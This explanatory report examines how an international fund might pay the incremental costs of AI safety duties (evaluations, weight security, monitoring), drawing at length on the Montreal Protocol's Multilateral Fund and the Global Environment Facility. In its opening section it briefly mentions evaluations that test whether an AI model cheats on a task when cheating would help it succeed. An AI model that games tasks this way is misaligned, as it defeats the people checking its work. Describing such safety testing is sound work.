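# Measuring and financing the incremental costs of AI safety compliance internationally

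## What is an incremental cost, and why would an international fund pay it?

Governments increasingly require developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and monitor how people use them. The incremental cost of these duties is the difference between what a developer now spends and what it would have spent without them. Much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. If a company in a mid-sized country trains a model that could help someone spread a disease, a careful test before release protects people everywhere, but the company pays for it. The company, or the government that imposed the test, can reasonably ask who should pay the incremental cost.

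Governments faced the same question when negotiating environmental treaties around 1990, and they responded by creating two funds. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for work on problems such as climate change and the loss of species. Both funds exist to pay "agreed incremental costs", and decades of experience at both have shown that these costs can be hard to determine.

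### The three AI duties

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model to break into a computer network they built for the test, and record how far it gets. They might also give it a task in which cheating would help it succeed, and see whether it cheats.

Security hardening means protecting a model's weights, its code and the data centres that hold them against theft and sabotage. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Hardening measures range from locks and staff vetting to cutting a network off from the internet.

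Monitoring starts when a model goes into use. The developer watches the model and its users for signs of misuse or malfunction, keeps records, and reports incidents to an authority.

All three duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose models. But a developer would do some of this work without a rule. It guards its weights partly because they are among its most valuable property, so much of its security spending is a joint cost, one that serves both its own interest and the common good. It probably has less reason of its own to find out whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. A fund that paid for these duties would have to work out how much of the work a developer does for its own benefit and how much it does for others.

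### The definition, with an example

The separation takes the form of a subtraction:

IC = C(with duty) − C(baseline)

The incremental cost of a duty is what a developer or country spends when it takes on the duty, minus what it would have spent if the fund had paid nothing. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) used a very similar definition in its 1996 policy. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007), analysts were to take the expenditure on the supported activity and subtract the saving on whatever activity it replaced. The result is the extra cost to a country of choosing the globally better course over one that would have been "sufficient in the national interest".

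In a hypothetical case, a developer already spends $3 million a year testing its own models and another $1 million on an audit that a large customer demands. A new rule then requires it to hire outside evaluators, who charge $8 million. The customer accepts the evaluators' report in place of the audit, so the developer cancels the audit.

| Yearly spending ($ million) | Baseline | With duty |
|---|---|---|
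| In-house testing | 3 | 3 |
| Audit for the customer | 1 | 0 |
| Outside evaluation | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 11 |

The incremental cost is $11 million − $4 million = $7 million. The evaluators' invoice is for $8 million, but the duty also saved the developer $1 million, so a fund that paid the whole invoice would overpay by $1 million. The Montreal Protocol's list of payable costs, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, requires funders to take savings into account case by case and check that no item appears twice.

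An outsider can verify the invoice but not the $4 million baseline, because once the rule applies nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it. If the developer claims it would have cut its in-house testing to $1 million, the baseline falls to $2 million and the incremental cost rises to $9 million, even though the tests are the same. According to the GEF's 1996 policy, expenditure figures are usually easy to obtain, savings figures are harder to obtain, and the incremental cost estimate is very sensitive to the baseline.

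Another question is which costs to count. If an evaluation delays a release by a month, the developer loses a month of sales, a loss that appears on no invoice. According to GEF IEO, the GEF's policy required analysts to reflect such opportunity costs in the incremental cost, but it also favoured relying on outlays that others could monitor, because this avoided controversial valuations and made agreement more likely. *The incremental costs of global environmental benefits*, a GEF working paper by King, described incremental cost as central to the environmental conventions and "not well understood".

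In practice, the fund pays the agreed incremental cost, which is the figure it settles on with the recipient by rule or negotiation. A payment should also meet the condition of additionality, meaning that it brings about something that would not have happened otherwise. If the developer in the example had planned to hire the outside evaluators anyway, its incremental cost would be zero and the fund's money would buy no extra safety.

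### Why other countries might pay

The case for paying rests on the theory of public goods. A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it helped to pay. Suppose that the outside evaluation is worth $2 million in avoided harm to each of ten countries, including the developer's own. The world as a whole gains $20 million for $7 million. The developer's home country, looking only at itself, would gain $2 million for $7 million, and it has good reason to leave the rule off its books. The same trap appears whenever

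b < IC < N × b

where b is the benefit to each country and N is the number of countries. Every country then does better if all of them act, and each does better still if the others act and it does not.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives a real example from climate policy. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that global carbon dioxide emissions should fall by 20 per cent by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg individually pledged to meet the target, and none did. Barrett's explanation is that a country acting alone to cut emissions incurs high costs and gets little benefit.

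A transfer can change this calculation. In the example, any payment above $5 million leaves the home country better off with the rule than without it. If the nine other countries split the full $7 million, each pays about $0.8 million for a benefit worth $2 million. The full amount is more than the home country needs to come out ahead, because it also keeps its own $2 million of benefit. The GEF's policy still did not deduct domestic benefits from the payment, under its reading of "full" incremental cost. *Financial Transfers*, a study of climate cooperation, argues that without transfers, many countries would refuse an agreement that is efficient for the world, and only partial or weaker agreements would survive. It adds that the transfer mechanisms of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have run into practical and conceptual difficulties.

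One of these difficulties appears in the example, where each of the nine contributors would prefer that the other eight paid. A fund is itself a public good for its donors, so it needs some rule or pressure to keep them contributing.

The best-known evidence that payment works comes from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Neither China nor India signed it until its parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, an online edition of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the treaty also bans trade in ozone-depleting substances, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Barrett regards this ban as the main incentive to join, and notes that the threat worked so well that the parties never had to carry it out.

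The treaty included the ban from 1987, but the two largest developing countries held out until the money came. The threat alone therefore seems not to have been enough for them, though nobody tried offering money without the threat. Barrett also describes the starting conditions as unusually favourable because ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones.

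### The case for making the risk creator pay

Many people would object that the developer should pay the $7 million itself. It chose to build the model, it expects to profit from it, and making the product safe is part of the cost of making it. Environmental law calls this view the polluter-pays principle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, first formulated it internationally in 1972. The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) explains that the polluter should pay for the measures that public authorities decide on to keep the environment in an acceptable state.

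The principle has an economic basis as well as a moral one. When a product's price leaves out part of the harm it does or the cost of preventing that harm, people buy too much of it. A subsidy for pollution control keeps the price too low and so encourages the polluting activity. It also distorts trade, since a producer whose government or foreign donors pay for its compliance can undercut a rival that pays for its own. Both arguments apply to AI with little change. If someone else pays for a frontier developer's safety tests, the developer can charge less for its model or spend more on training the next one.

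The OECD has also applied the polluter-pays principle to hazardous installations, where the person legally in charge of the site counts as the polluter and bears the cost of preventing accidents. An AI developer holding a model with dangerous abilities is in a rather similar position, because it controls something that could cause harm, even though the harm may never happen.

Between countries, however, the polluter-pays principle is not enough to get an evaluation done. It allocates the cost of measures that a public authority has already decided on, and no authority can impose an AI rule on every country. In the example, the home government could make its developer pay the $7 million, but it has little reason to if most of the benefit goes abroad and rival developers elsewhere face no such rule. The nine other countries can insist that the developer ought to pay and still end up with no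 evaluation. A defender of polluter-pays can fairly object that paying governments that hold out, while giving nothing to those that required evaluations early, would encourage others to hold out too.

The OECD's own account of the polluter-pays principle includes arguments for both positions. It acknowledges that the principle was not originally meant for global pollution, and that the OECD's recommendations do not apply it to developing countries. It also cites economists who hold that having the victim pay the polluter is sometimes the most efficient solution. But it reports the argument that polluters should pay whether the damage is local or global, and the worry that aid to producers in developing countries could distort world trade.

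The Montreal Protocol in effect applied both ideas. Industrialised countries paid for their own compliance and also contributed to a fund for the other countries. This division made sense because the recipients were poorer countries that had contributed little to the problem. It makes less sense when the party asking for money is one of the richest companies in the world.

### The two funds

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990, three years after the treaty, and the Fund dates its establishment to 1991. Under the treaty's financing clause, *Article 10* in the Ozone Secretariat's text, industrialised members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget among its members. The money goes to the developing countries that Article 5 of the Protocol entitles to support, and it must cover "all agreed incremental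 costs" of their compliance. An executive committee drawn from both groups works out the rules. From 1991 to 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Countries that used large amounts of the chemicals the Protocol controls received more than ten times as much as those that used little.

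Despite the word "all", the parties still bargain hard over the Fund's budget. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to an Ozone Secretariat meeting document. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set the previous budget at $965 million, with about $526 million in new contributions, so new money has fallen by nearly a third.

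The GEF started as a pilot in 1991. The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Incremental cost principle* describes the GEF's aim as giving less industrialised countries "financial incentives" to protect the global commons. Representatives of 73 states accepted a permanent structure in March 1994, and it took effect that July, according to the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). Donor countries pledge money every four years, and developing countries receive it, mostly as grants. GEF (2026) puts the total so far at more than $27 billion, and the budget for July 2026 to June 2030 at $3.9 billion. GEF (2025) counted more than 5,700 projects in 170 countries.

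Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the GEF does not generally aim to cover the whole incremental cost. When GEF IEO examined the GEF's projects in 2006, the GEF was paying about 40 per cent of that cost on average. The rest was cofinancing, money for the same project from other sources such as governments and development banks. The GEF later dropped the formal calculation but kept the principle behind it.

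Neither fund can pay for AI safety. The Multilateral Fund's mandate is limited to the Montreal Protocol, and the GEF's covers biodiversity, climate change, land degradation, international waters, and chemicals and waste. As of December 2026, no other international body appears to reimburse the cost of evaluations, security hardening or monitoring across borders. For now, the developers that do the work pay for it, along with any governments that choose to help them.

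## How does the Multilateral Fund decide what to pay?

The Multilateral Fund starts with a list of costs it may pay, then applies rules about which factories qualify and how much each can receive. In 2025, the executive committee that writes these rules had seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones. Most factories receive a grant based on how many kilograms of chemical they stop using, which can be much less than the switch costs them.

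The committee has dealt with three main families of chemicals in turn. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the original ozone-damaging refrigerants and foaming agents. Many factories replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to HFCs. Most developing countries must cut HFCs to 10 per cent below a reference level by 2029.

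### The list of payable costs

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which the parties agreed on in 1992, covers companies that make the chemicals, factories that use them in products such as refrigerators, and owners of the finished equipment. A factory can claim the capital cost of conversion, as well as the costs of patents, designs, retraining, research, and any increase in royalties. An equipment owner can claim for replacing a machine early, or for collecting and recycling the chemical inside it.

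A substitute may also cost more than the old chemical. The Fund pays this recurring extra cost only for a transition period, and the committee decides how long that period lasts. The list describes the money as an incentive to adopt new technology early, whereas a permanent payment would be an ongoing subsidy for the factory's products.

If a company shuts a chemical plant before it wears out, the Fund can compensate the company for the idle capacity, but only if no new or converted capacity replaces it. If the company builds a replacement, the Fund can help pay for a plant of equivalent capacity, so the company cannot collect for both the closed plant and its replacement.

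The list's general principles apply to every claim. The committee should deduct savings, avoid double counting and choose the cheapest effective option. But it should also consider the recipient's industrial strategy and avoid deindustrialisation and lost export revenue, and a government can cite these principles to argue for a more expensive technology. The committee can also accept costs that are not on the list.

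### Which factories qualify

A company could install new equipment for a chemical that the treaty is about to restrict, then ask the Fund to replace it. To prevent this, the committee sets a cut-off date, and capacity installed after that date does not qualify. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives the HFC cut-off as 1 January 2020 for countries whose treaty limits depend on their HFC use in 2020–2022, and 1 January 2024 for countries whose limits depend on their use in 2024–2026.

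These cut-off dates can be hard to maintain. The rules once excluded factories built after 1995, but in 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs and told the committee to change the rules. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) describes a later cut-off, 21 September 2007, for foam manufacturers that used an imported chemical mixture containing HCFCs. A manufacturer of this kind that built its factory in 2000 could now have a claim to funding.

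The Fund also tries not to pay for making a factory better than it was before the conversion. In 2010 the committee confirmed that the main characteristics of refrigerator and air-conditioner components should stay largely the same after a conversion. If no similar component exists for the new refrigerant, the Fund will pay for an improved one, but only as far as the conversion requires. The owner pays for other improvements, such as a larger production line or a quieter compressor.

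Foreign ownership also reduces a grant. By 1992 the committee had first ruled on factories owned by transnational corporations, according to an early UNEP report to the parties. The treaty's expert panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), allows for foreign ownership when it estimates how much money the Fund needs. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) cuts its manufacturing figures by 15 per cent because part of the ownership may be ineligible.

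For exports, the committee looks at the share of production that goes to industrialised countries. In 2009 it chose to measure that share by chemical content rather than by number of units or value, with the option of using a figure for the whole sector. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. If a factory exports half of its 1,000 coolers, and each exported cooler holds 0.2 kg of refrigerant while each domestic one holds 0.8 kg, it exports 50 per cent of its units but only 20 per cent of its refrigerant.

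Both deductions probably serve partly as an additionality test. A subsidiary may convert because its parent company is converting everywhere, and an exporter may have to convert because its customers' governments no longer accept the old chemical. The Fund pays less where these reasons are more likely to apply, without having to prove them in each case.

The last limit applies to the country as a whole. The committee fixes a starting point, which is the amount of chemical use that can ever qualify for payment, and subtracts each reduction it funds:

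remaining eligible use = starting point − reductions already funded

A country with a starting point of 1,000 tonnes that has received money to eliminate 300 tonnes can ask for money to eliminate 700 more. If its factories later expand and its use rises to 1,500 tonnes, it can't get funding for the increase. For HFCs, the committee counts in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weight each chemical by its effect on the climate.

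The starting point also gave governments a reason to disclose their factories. Under the 2010 rules, a country that wanted help with the imported foam mixture had to list the firms using it. Any quantity it left out of its national strategy lost eligibility. Local firms that made the mixture received help only for what they sold at home, but the committee subtracted everything they used from the starting point, so their countries gave up future claims on the exported part without receiving money for it.

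### The price per kilogram

Once the committee knows which costs are eligible, it compares them with the amount of chemical that the project will eliminate. The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most it will normally pay per kilogram. A separate figure limits the part of the grant that can go towards higher running costs. The HFC guidelines, which the committee adopted in December 2024, set these amounts for larger factories:

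| Type of factory | Threshold ($ per kg) | Running costs ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Residential air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

The committee judges other sectors, including industrial and transport refrigeration, case by case.

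Small factories spread the cost of new equipment over fewer kilograms, so they get a higher threshold. The increase is 32 per cent for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes of HFCs or less, and 40 per cent for foam firms that use 20 tonnes or less. Because firms above these limits get no increase, a commercial refrigeration firm using 15 tonnes can receive up to $326,700, while one using 16 tonnes can receive at most $264,000.

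A firm near the cutoff for small-firm status would benefit from appearing smaller. The committee seems to have foreseen this, because it counts HFC use across the whole enterprise, not just on the line being converted. It also denies small-firm status to any company that makes more than 40,000 units a year or has a multinational owner.

For the repair trade in small countries, where the chemical passes through many workshops, the Fund offers a sum based on the country's total use in servicing instead of adding up each workshop's costs. The sum ranges from $135,000 for less than 15 tonnes a year to $360,000 for 300 to 360 tonnes. The country must still show that it needs the money, and in return it must meet its 10 per cent reduction without asking for more money.

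### A factory conversion, step by step

This example uses an invented factory, but the cut-off date, threshold and running-cost limit are the real ones for HFCs. The factory makes commercial refrigerators and uses 50,000 kg of HFCs a year. An older line uses 40,000 kg, and a line added in 2022 uses the other 10,000 kg. The country's cut-off date is 1 January 2020.

The company asks for $600,000 for equipment, safety measures and training on the older line, $160,000 for the newer line, and $110,000 for a machine that would raise output. Its substitute refrigerant and parts cost an extra $8.00 per kilogram of HFC replaced, or $400,000 in total. It can sell its old equipment for $30,000. Foreign investors own 25 per cent of the company, and 20 per cent of its production, measured by refrigerant, goes to industrialised countries.

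| Step | Change ($) | Running total ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross request | | 1,270,000 |
| Remove the 2022 line's equipment and running costs | −240,000 | 1,030,000 |
| Remove the machine that raises output | −110,000 | 920,000 |
| Subtract the sale of old equipment | −30,000 | 890,000 |
| Limit running costs to $5.50 per kg | −100,000 | 790,000 |
| Apply the threshold of $16.50 per kg | −130,000 | 660,000 |
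| Subtract the foreign-owned 25 per cent | −165,000 | 495,000 |
| Subtract the exported 20 per cent | −99,000 | 396,000 |

For simplicity, the last two steps reduce the grant in direct proportion. Written as a formula, the calculation is:

grant = (1 − f) × (1 − x) × min(K + aQ − S, tQ)

Here f is the foreign-owned share, x is the exported share, K is eligible capital cost, a is the running-cost limit per kilogram, Q is the eligible quantity of HFC, S is savings and t is the threshold. "Min" means that the Fund uses the smaller of the two amounts.

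Converting both lines, excluding the machine that raises output, costs the company $1.13 million after savings. The agreed incremental cost of $396,000 is about 35 per cent of that. If the Fund's rules are roughly right, some of the difference is spending the company would have had to do anyway. The rest is a real cost to its owners or customers.

### Paying to close chemical plants

Closing a plant that makes the chemical is harder to price because the owner loses future profits, for which the Fund has no invoice. Under the HFC guidelines, the committee can pay for lost profits, compensation for displaced workers, and dismantling.

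A hypothetical plant makes a profit of $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the profits lost by closing it are worth about $38 million today if it would have run for another five years, and about $61 million if it would have run for another ten. The owner knows more than the Fund about the plant's condition and likely customers, and has a financial incentive to argue for ten years. The plant's remaining life is even harder to estimate because the treaty's own limits would eventually shrink the market whether or not the Fund paid.

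The committee has dealt with these questions mainly through national agreements with the large producers. According to UNEP, its agenda in 2008 included production closure in India and the management of money left unspent under earlier agreements. In 2010 it changed its CFC agreements with China and India after the parties asked it to consider letting the two countries make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for products such as asthma inhalers. It also drew up terms for a technical audit of HCFC plants in developing countries. An audit can establish what a plant makes and how well it works, but the profit the plant would have made still has to be negotiated.

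China's agreements are still running. TEAP's estimate includes $23.5 million for 2027–2029, and the same amount for 2030–2032, for the third stage of China's plan to end HCFC production. TEAP expects that neither China nor India will need money to close HFC plants in 2027–2029, because both already produce well below their upcoming limits. If their output stays there, a closure payment in those years would not meet the additionality test.

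The committee still has no general formula for compensating HFC producers. In 2024 it agreed to consider them case by case once their governments had reported official production data. Basing payments on output could encourage producers to make more beforehand, as has happened in similar schemes.

### The dispute over HFC rules

The 2024 guidelines took the committee about eight years. The parties' final decision gave it two years to revise its rules, one more than a text from the Kigali negotiations would have allowed (both published by the Ozone Secretariat). By November 2017 the committee was working from a draft and a separate list of unresolved points (Multilateral Fund, *Decision 80/76*). In June 2018 it agreed to continue the talks at another meeting (Multilateral Fund, *Decision 81/67*, 2018), and it did not settle the main rules until December 2024.

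One of the main questions was how to treat factories that had already converted. A refrigerator maker might have switched from CFCs to HCFCs in the 1990s and then to HFCs in the 2010s, sometimes with the Fund's help, and now has to switch again. A donor could reasonably object that it has already paid to clean up this factory. The factory's owner could answer that each switch followed the rules at the time, and that the Kigali Amendment created a new duty with a new cost.

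The owner has the better argument under the definition of incremental cost, because an earlier grant does not make the next conversion cheaper. But if the Fund promises to pay for every later conversion, the owner has less reason to choose a lasting solution the first time.

Some evidence supports this worry. The rules for the first round of HCFC projects offered 25 per cent more money for substitutes with a low effect on the climate. The campaign group EIA told the committee that this bonus had been key to many such projects but had not stopped some factories from moving to HFCs. Some of those factories can now apply to the Fund for another grant.

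The committee decided largely in favour of the factories. Those that moved to HFCs while phasing out CFCs or HCFCs can receive money on the same terms as first-time applicants. The same applies to factories that adopted HFCs after October 2016, when the parties agreed to phase HFCs down, if they did so under plans the committee had already approved. A factory that moved with the Fund's help to an HFC that causes less warming, because nothing better was available, may receive another grant if its country needs the reduction to reach the final HFC limit.

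The committee made firms that had switched to HFCs at their own expense eligible for grants, with a deadline of 2025 for those that moved from HCFCs to HFCs with a strong climate effect. The Fund pays for their next conversion but does not refund the last one. Their earlier switch might suggest that they did not need a grant, but excluding them would have treated them worse than competitors that waited for the Fund's money.

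The committee had faced a version of this problem in 1992, when it considered projects that had gone ahead without its approval. It decided that the Fund could cover their costs if they met the usual criteria and the country had already joined the treaty. Such a rule protects those who act early, but it can also lead the Fund to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

The 2024 agreement still left out the formula for each country's HFC starting point. The committee made a decision on that in May 2025 and plans to consider the level of the starting point in 2029. Countries still received money in the meantime. The committee had agreed on payments for the repair trade in 2023, before it agreed on payments for factories, and by October 2026 it had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

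### What the parties paid for 2027–2029

The same rules also affect the Fund's budget. Every three years, TEAP takes the chemical use that countries must eliminate, multiplies it by a cost per kilogram, and adds the cost of government ozone offices and administration. In May 2026, it estimated that the Fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029.

The parties had asked TEAP to use past project costs as well as the committee's thresholds. For countries' remaining HCFC use, average past project costs gave an estimate of $428 million, compared with $549 million using the thresholds, so projects had tended to cost less than the thresholds allowed. TEAP could not make the same comparison for HFCs because too few projects had got far enough.

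More than half of the $473 million gap between the low and high totals comes from timing. TEAP considered two schedules for paying out HFC money, which total almost the same over the nine years to 2035, but one pays out about $270 million more in 2027–2029. TEAP also warned that including the cost of project management offices and dropping the deduction for foreign ownership could together raise its estimate by around 15 per cent.

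In July the parties gave TEAP further guidance for a second estimate, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on the talks. The new range was slightly lower, at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the final negotiations. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, about 57 per cent of the low end of that range.

The Ozone Secretariat described the $695 million replenishment as adequate support. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the amount did not reflect countries' real needs. The Fund's past budgets can support either view. The total is the second largest in TEAP's record of three-year budgets, after the $965 million for 2024–2026. But the $360 million of new money is the smallest contribution since the initial $240 million for 1991–1993, before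 adjusting for inflation.

Donors had one good reason to doubt the estimate, since the Fund had evidently been unable to spend all its money. The other $335 million comes from money carried over from earlier years, equal to more than a third of the previous budget. Needs may have been lower than the formula implied, or projects may only have been late, in which case the money will still be needed. TEAP's method estimates what compliance should cost under certain assumptions, but donors are not committed to paying that amount.

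### Why the calculation worked

Despite these disputes, the Fund has calculated and approved grants for thousands of projects. It had the great advantage that everyone could measure refrigerant by weight. A factory buys refrigerant by the kilogram, so an inspector can compare its purchases with its production, and governments report national figures under the treaty. A kilogram of a given HFC is the same in Ghana as in Argentina, so it is reasonable to use one price limit for both.

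The Fund also dealt with a fairly small number of chemicals and mostly with identifiable factories. To estimate the cost of ending HCFC use in manufacturing, TEAP had to consider only 15 of the larger consuming countries. For HFC production, it looked at just two, China and India.

Suppliers could quote prices for the substitutes and the equipment needed to use them, and many were cheap. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) cites an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 76 per cent of the possible cuts in fluorinated gases in 2030 would cost less than $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

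The baseline was usually plausible too, because a factory with working equipment and a cheap, familiar refrigerant would probably have kept using that refrigerant. The committee could treat exporters, foreign subsidiaries and early movers as exceptions and write a rule for each. A fund whose typical applicant already planned to do much of the work would need a far more careful baseline. The GEF, which funded a wider range of projects, had much more trouble with baselines.

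Measurement is incomplete even for chemicals. The Fund can count the kilograms a factory buys more easily than the kilograms that escape from a chemical plant. In November 2026 the parties discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making an HCFC. Scientists had found a gap between the emissions countries report and the amounts observed in the atmosphere. The parties asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

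## Why did the Global Environment Facility stop calculating incremental costs?

The GEF stopped calculating incremental costs because the results rarely affected what it paid. For about ten years, every proposal had to include a calculation of the project's incremental cost. In 2006 the GEF's own evaluators found that most of these calculations were incomplete, and that staff usually decided the size of a grant before anyone did the calculation. The GEF then dropped the requirement but kept the principle that its money should pay for extra global benefits. Since then, it has had trouble checking whether projects follow that principle.

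### The 1996 method

The GEF's first projects, from 1991 to 1994, did not use incremental cost calculations. A review of this pilot phase called for an "acceptable methodology". In February 1996, the GEF issued a policy that, according to GEF IEO, required each proposal to cover six elements. The table applies them to an invented power project, with all costs converted to today's money.

| Element | Invented example |
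|---|---|
| Development goals and baseline | The country needs electricity and would build a coal plant for $200 million |
| Global environmental objective | Avoid the coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions |
| Alternative | A wind farm that supplies the same electricity for $230 million |
| Scope of the analysis (system boundary) | Both plants, plus power lines and the backup supply that wind needs |
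| Costs | A matrix that compares costs, domestic benefits and global benefits, and shows an incremental cost of $30 million |
| Process of agreement | How the energy ministry and the GEF's partners will settle these figures |

The system boundary can affect the incremental cost as much as prices can. If the backup supply accounts for $15 million of the wind farm's cost, leaving it out halves the incremental cost.

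The policy also included rules to stop applicants from inventing a convenient baseline. The baseline had to be something the country could afford and would find worth doing, and was supposed to come from existing national plans where possible. The applicant then had to show that the alternative would give the country the same domestic benefits as the baseline, usually at the lowest possible cost.

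The GEF handles funding for the UN treaties on climate change and biodiversity, which committed developed countries to pay the "full" incremental costs of developing countries. The 1996 policy therefore did not subtract domestic benefits. Suppose the wind farm also gives the country cleaner air worth $10 million. A fund that subtracted this benefit would pay $20 million, but under the GEF's policy the incremental cost would still be $30 million. The policy did subtract the $200 million that the country saved by not building the coal plant.

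Later guidance left out the word "full" and the saving on replaced activities. The evaluators blamed this for the common misunderstanding that the GEF should never pay for anything with a local benefit.

Another problem was that a country could get less money because it had already acted to protect the environment. Suppose two countries each need to spend $6 million a year to protect a forest. If one already spends $4 million and the other spends $1 million, their incremental costs are $2 million and $5 million.

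In 1995 the GEF's Council, its governing body, asked staff to apply a notion of "environmental reasonableness" so that the GEF would not penalise such countries. The 1996 policy listed "environmentally reasonable" among the features of a plausible baseline. But nobody defined the term, and it later dropped out of the GEF's discussions.

One interpretation is that the fund should use the same reasonable baseline for both countries. With a baseline of $2.5 million, each would receive $3.5 million, and the total would stay at $7 million. But the first country would then receive $1.5 million for work it was already doing, while the second would be $1.5 million short. Rewarding early action this way means that less of the money pays for additional work.

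### The search for one method

The GEF hoped to use the same method in every field. In 1993 its Secretariat, the permanent staff, started the Program for Measuring Incremental Cost for the Environment (PRINCE) to develop an interpretation of incremental cost that all the GEF's partner agencies could apply uniformly in every participating country.

The researchers concentrated on climate change because they expected the calculations to be simpler for physical equipment. According to GEF IEO, this work was useful in practice for the early climate projects, which mostly bought or subsidised technology. Their work on biodiversity, land degradation and shared waters was less detailed and more hypothetical.

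PRINCE had stopped operating by 1999, and its accounts closed in 2003 with about $1.1 million of its $3.05 million budget unspent, so it did not end for lack of money. In a 2006 survey of people who worked on GEF projects, nearly three-quarters did not know PRINCE's documents existed or did not find them useful.

The GEF began to relax its requirements in the late 1990s. Under procedures from 1997, a project that replaced one activity with another, such as a wind farm in place of a coal plant, still needed a costed baseline, but a project that only added something, such as training for park staff, needed only a budget and evidence that existing funding would continue. In 1999 the GEF told reviewers to rely mainly on a written explanation of what the project would add.

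But the GEF also stated that these documents did not replace the 1996 policy. Applicants therefore had one set of instructions that required numbers and another that gave them less importance, and nobody told them which took precedence.

### What the evaluators found

The GEF's evaluation office proposed an evaluation in June 2005. The Council agreed to it and discussed the results in December 2006. The evaluators checked whether 140 projects that the GEF had approved in 2005 included the required elements. Experts then graded a random sample of 86 projects on 37 criteria. The team also interviewed 55 people who designed or reviewed projects, and 159 people answered at least part of an online survey.

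The survey was not statistically representative, and the interviews included relatively few government officials. The project reviews are stronger evidence because they used the project documents themselves. All of these projects had already passed the GEF's review, so the GEF had accepted any gaps in their documents.

| Element | Present in the incremental cost section (% of projects) | Strong or adequate quality (%) |
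|---|---|---|
| Development goals and baseline | 75 | 63 |
| Global environmental objective | 36 | 80 |
| Alternative | 78 | 48 |
| System boundary | 22 | 49 |
| Costs | 84 | 46 |
| Process of agreement | 0 | 17 |

GEF IEO found that 64 per cent of projects covered only three of the six elements. The poor result for the global objective matters less than the weak treatment of costs, because most projects explained their objective elsewhere in the proposal. More than a third of projects described only one alternative to the baseline, so they gave no evidence that it was the cheapest. Only two projects expressed their incremental costs in today's money and stated the discount rate they had used.

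The most damaging finding was that the GEF's Secretariat and the agencies that ran its projects, mainly the World Bank and two United Nations bodies, usually settled on a range for the grant before the incremental cost was calculated. They considered how much money was available, which country would receive it and how much cofinancing they expected. The calculation came near the end, often from an international consultant, who made it fit the amount already chosen. One agency veteran told the evaluators, "You wave your magic wand and decide."

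Recipient countries had little part in this. The treaties promised them "agreed" incremental costs, but the GEF and the agencies usually presented the budget to them as already decided. Negotiation then covered only which activities within that budget the GEF would pay for. About 90 per cent of the agency staff the evaluators interviewed did not know they had to report how the parties had reached agreement.

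The concept was also hard to explain. Staff said it did not translate well into Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Swahili, and the GEF had published its guidelines only in English. In Nairobi, conservation workers told Swahili speakers that the GEF would help them do "what you do now but better". Most people who prepared proposals relied on copies of earlier successful ones and sometimes repeated the mistakes in them.

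The calculation could have been more useful if it had come before the funding decision. The evaluators compared the GEF with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which asks applicants for a "gap analysis", an estimate of what a health programme needs minus the money already available or planned. This is very close to an incremental cost calculation, but the Global Fund requires it before deciding how much to pay.

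According to the projects' own figures, the GEF paid about 40 per cent of incremental costs, or $5.2 million of the average project's $13.3 million. Others paid the remaining $8.1 million, which is $1.60 for each GEF dollar. The GEF usually cited a ratio of four to one, which included money for the baseline. Even the lower ratio is uncertain, because it uses incremental cost figures that the same evaluation had shown to be unreliable.

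### Why the method suited equipment

The calculation worked best for projects that replaced one piece of equipment with another. A power company can get prices for a coal boiler and a wind turbine and say which it would normally buy. The Multilateral Fund's list of payable costs had the same advantage.

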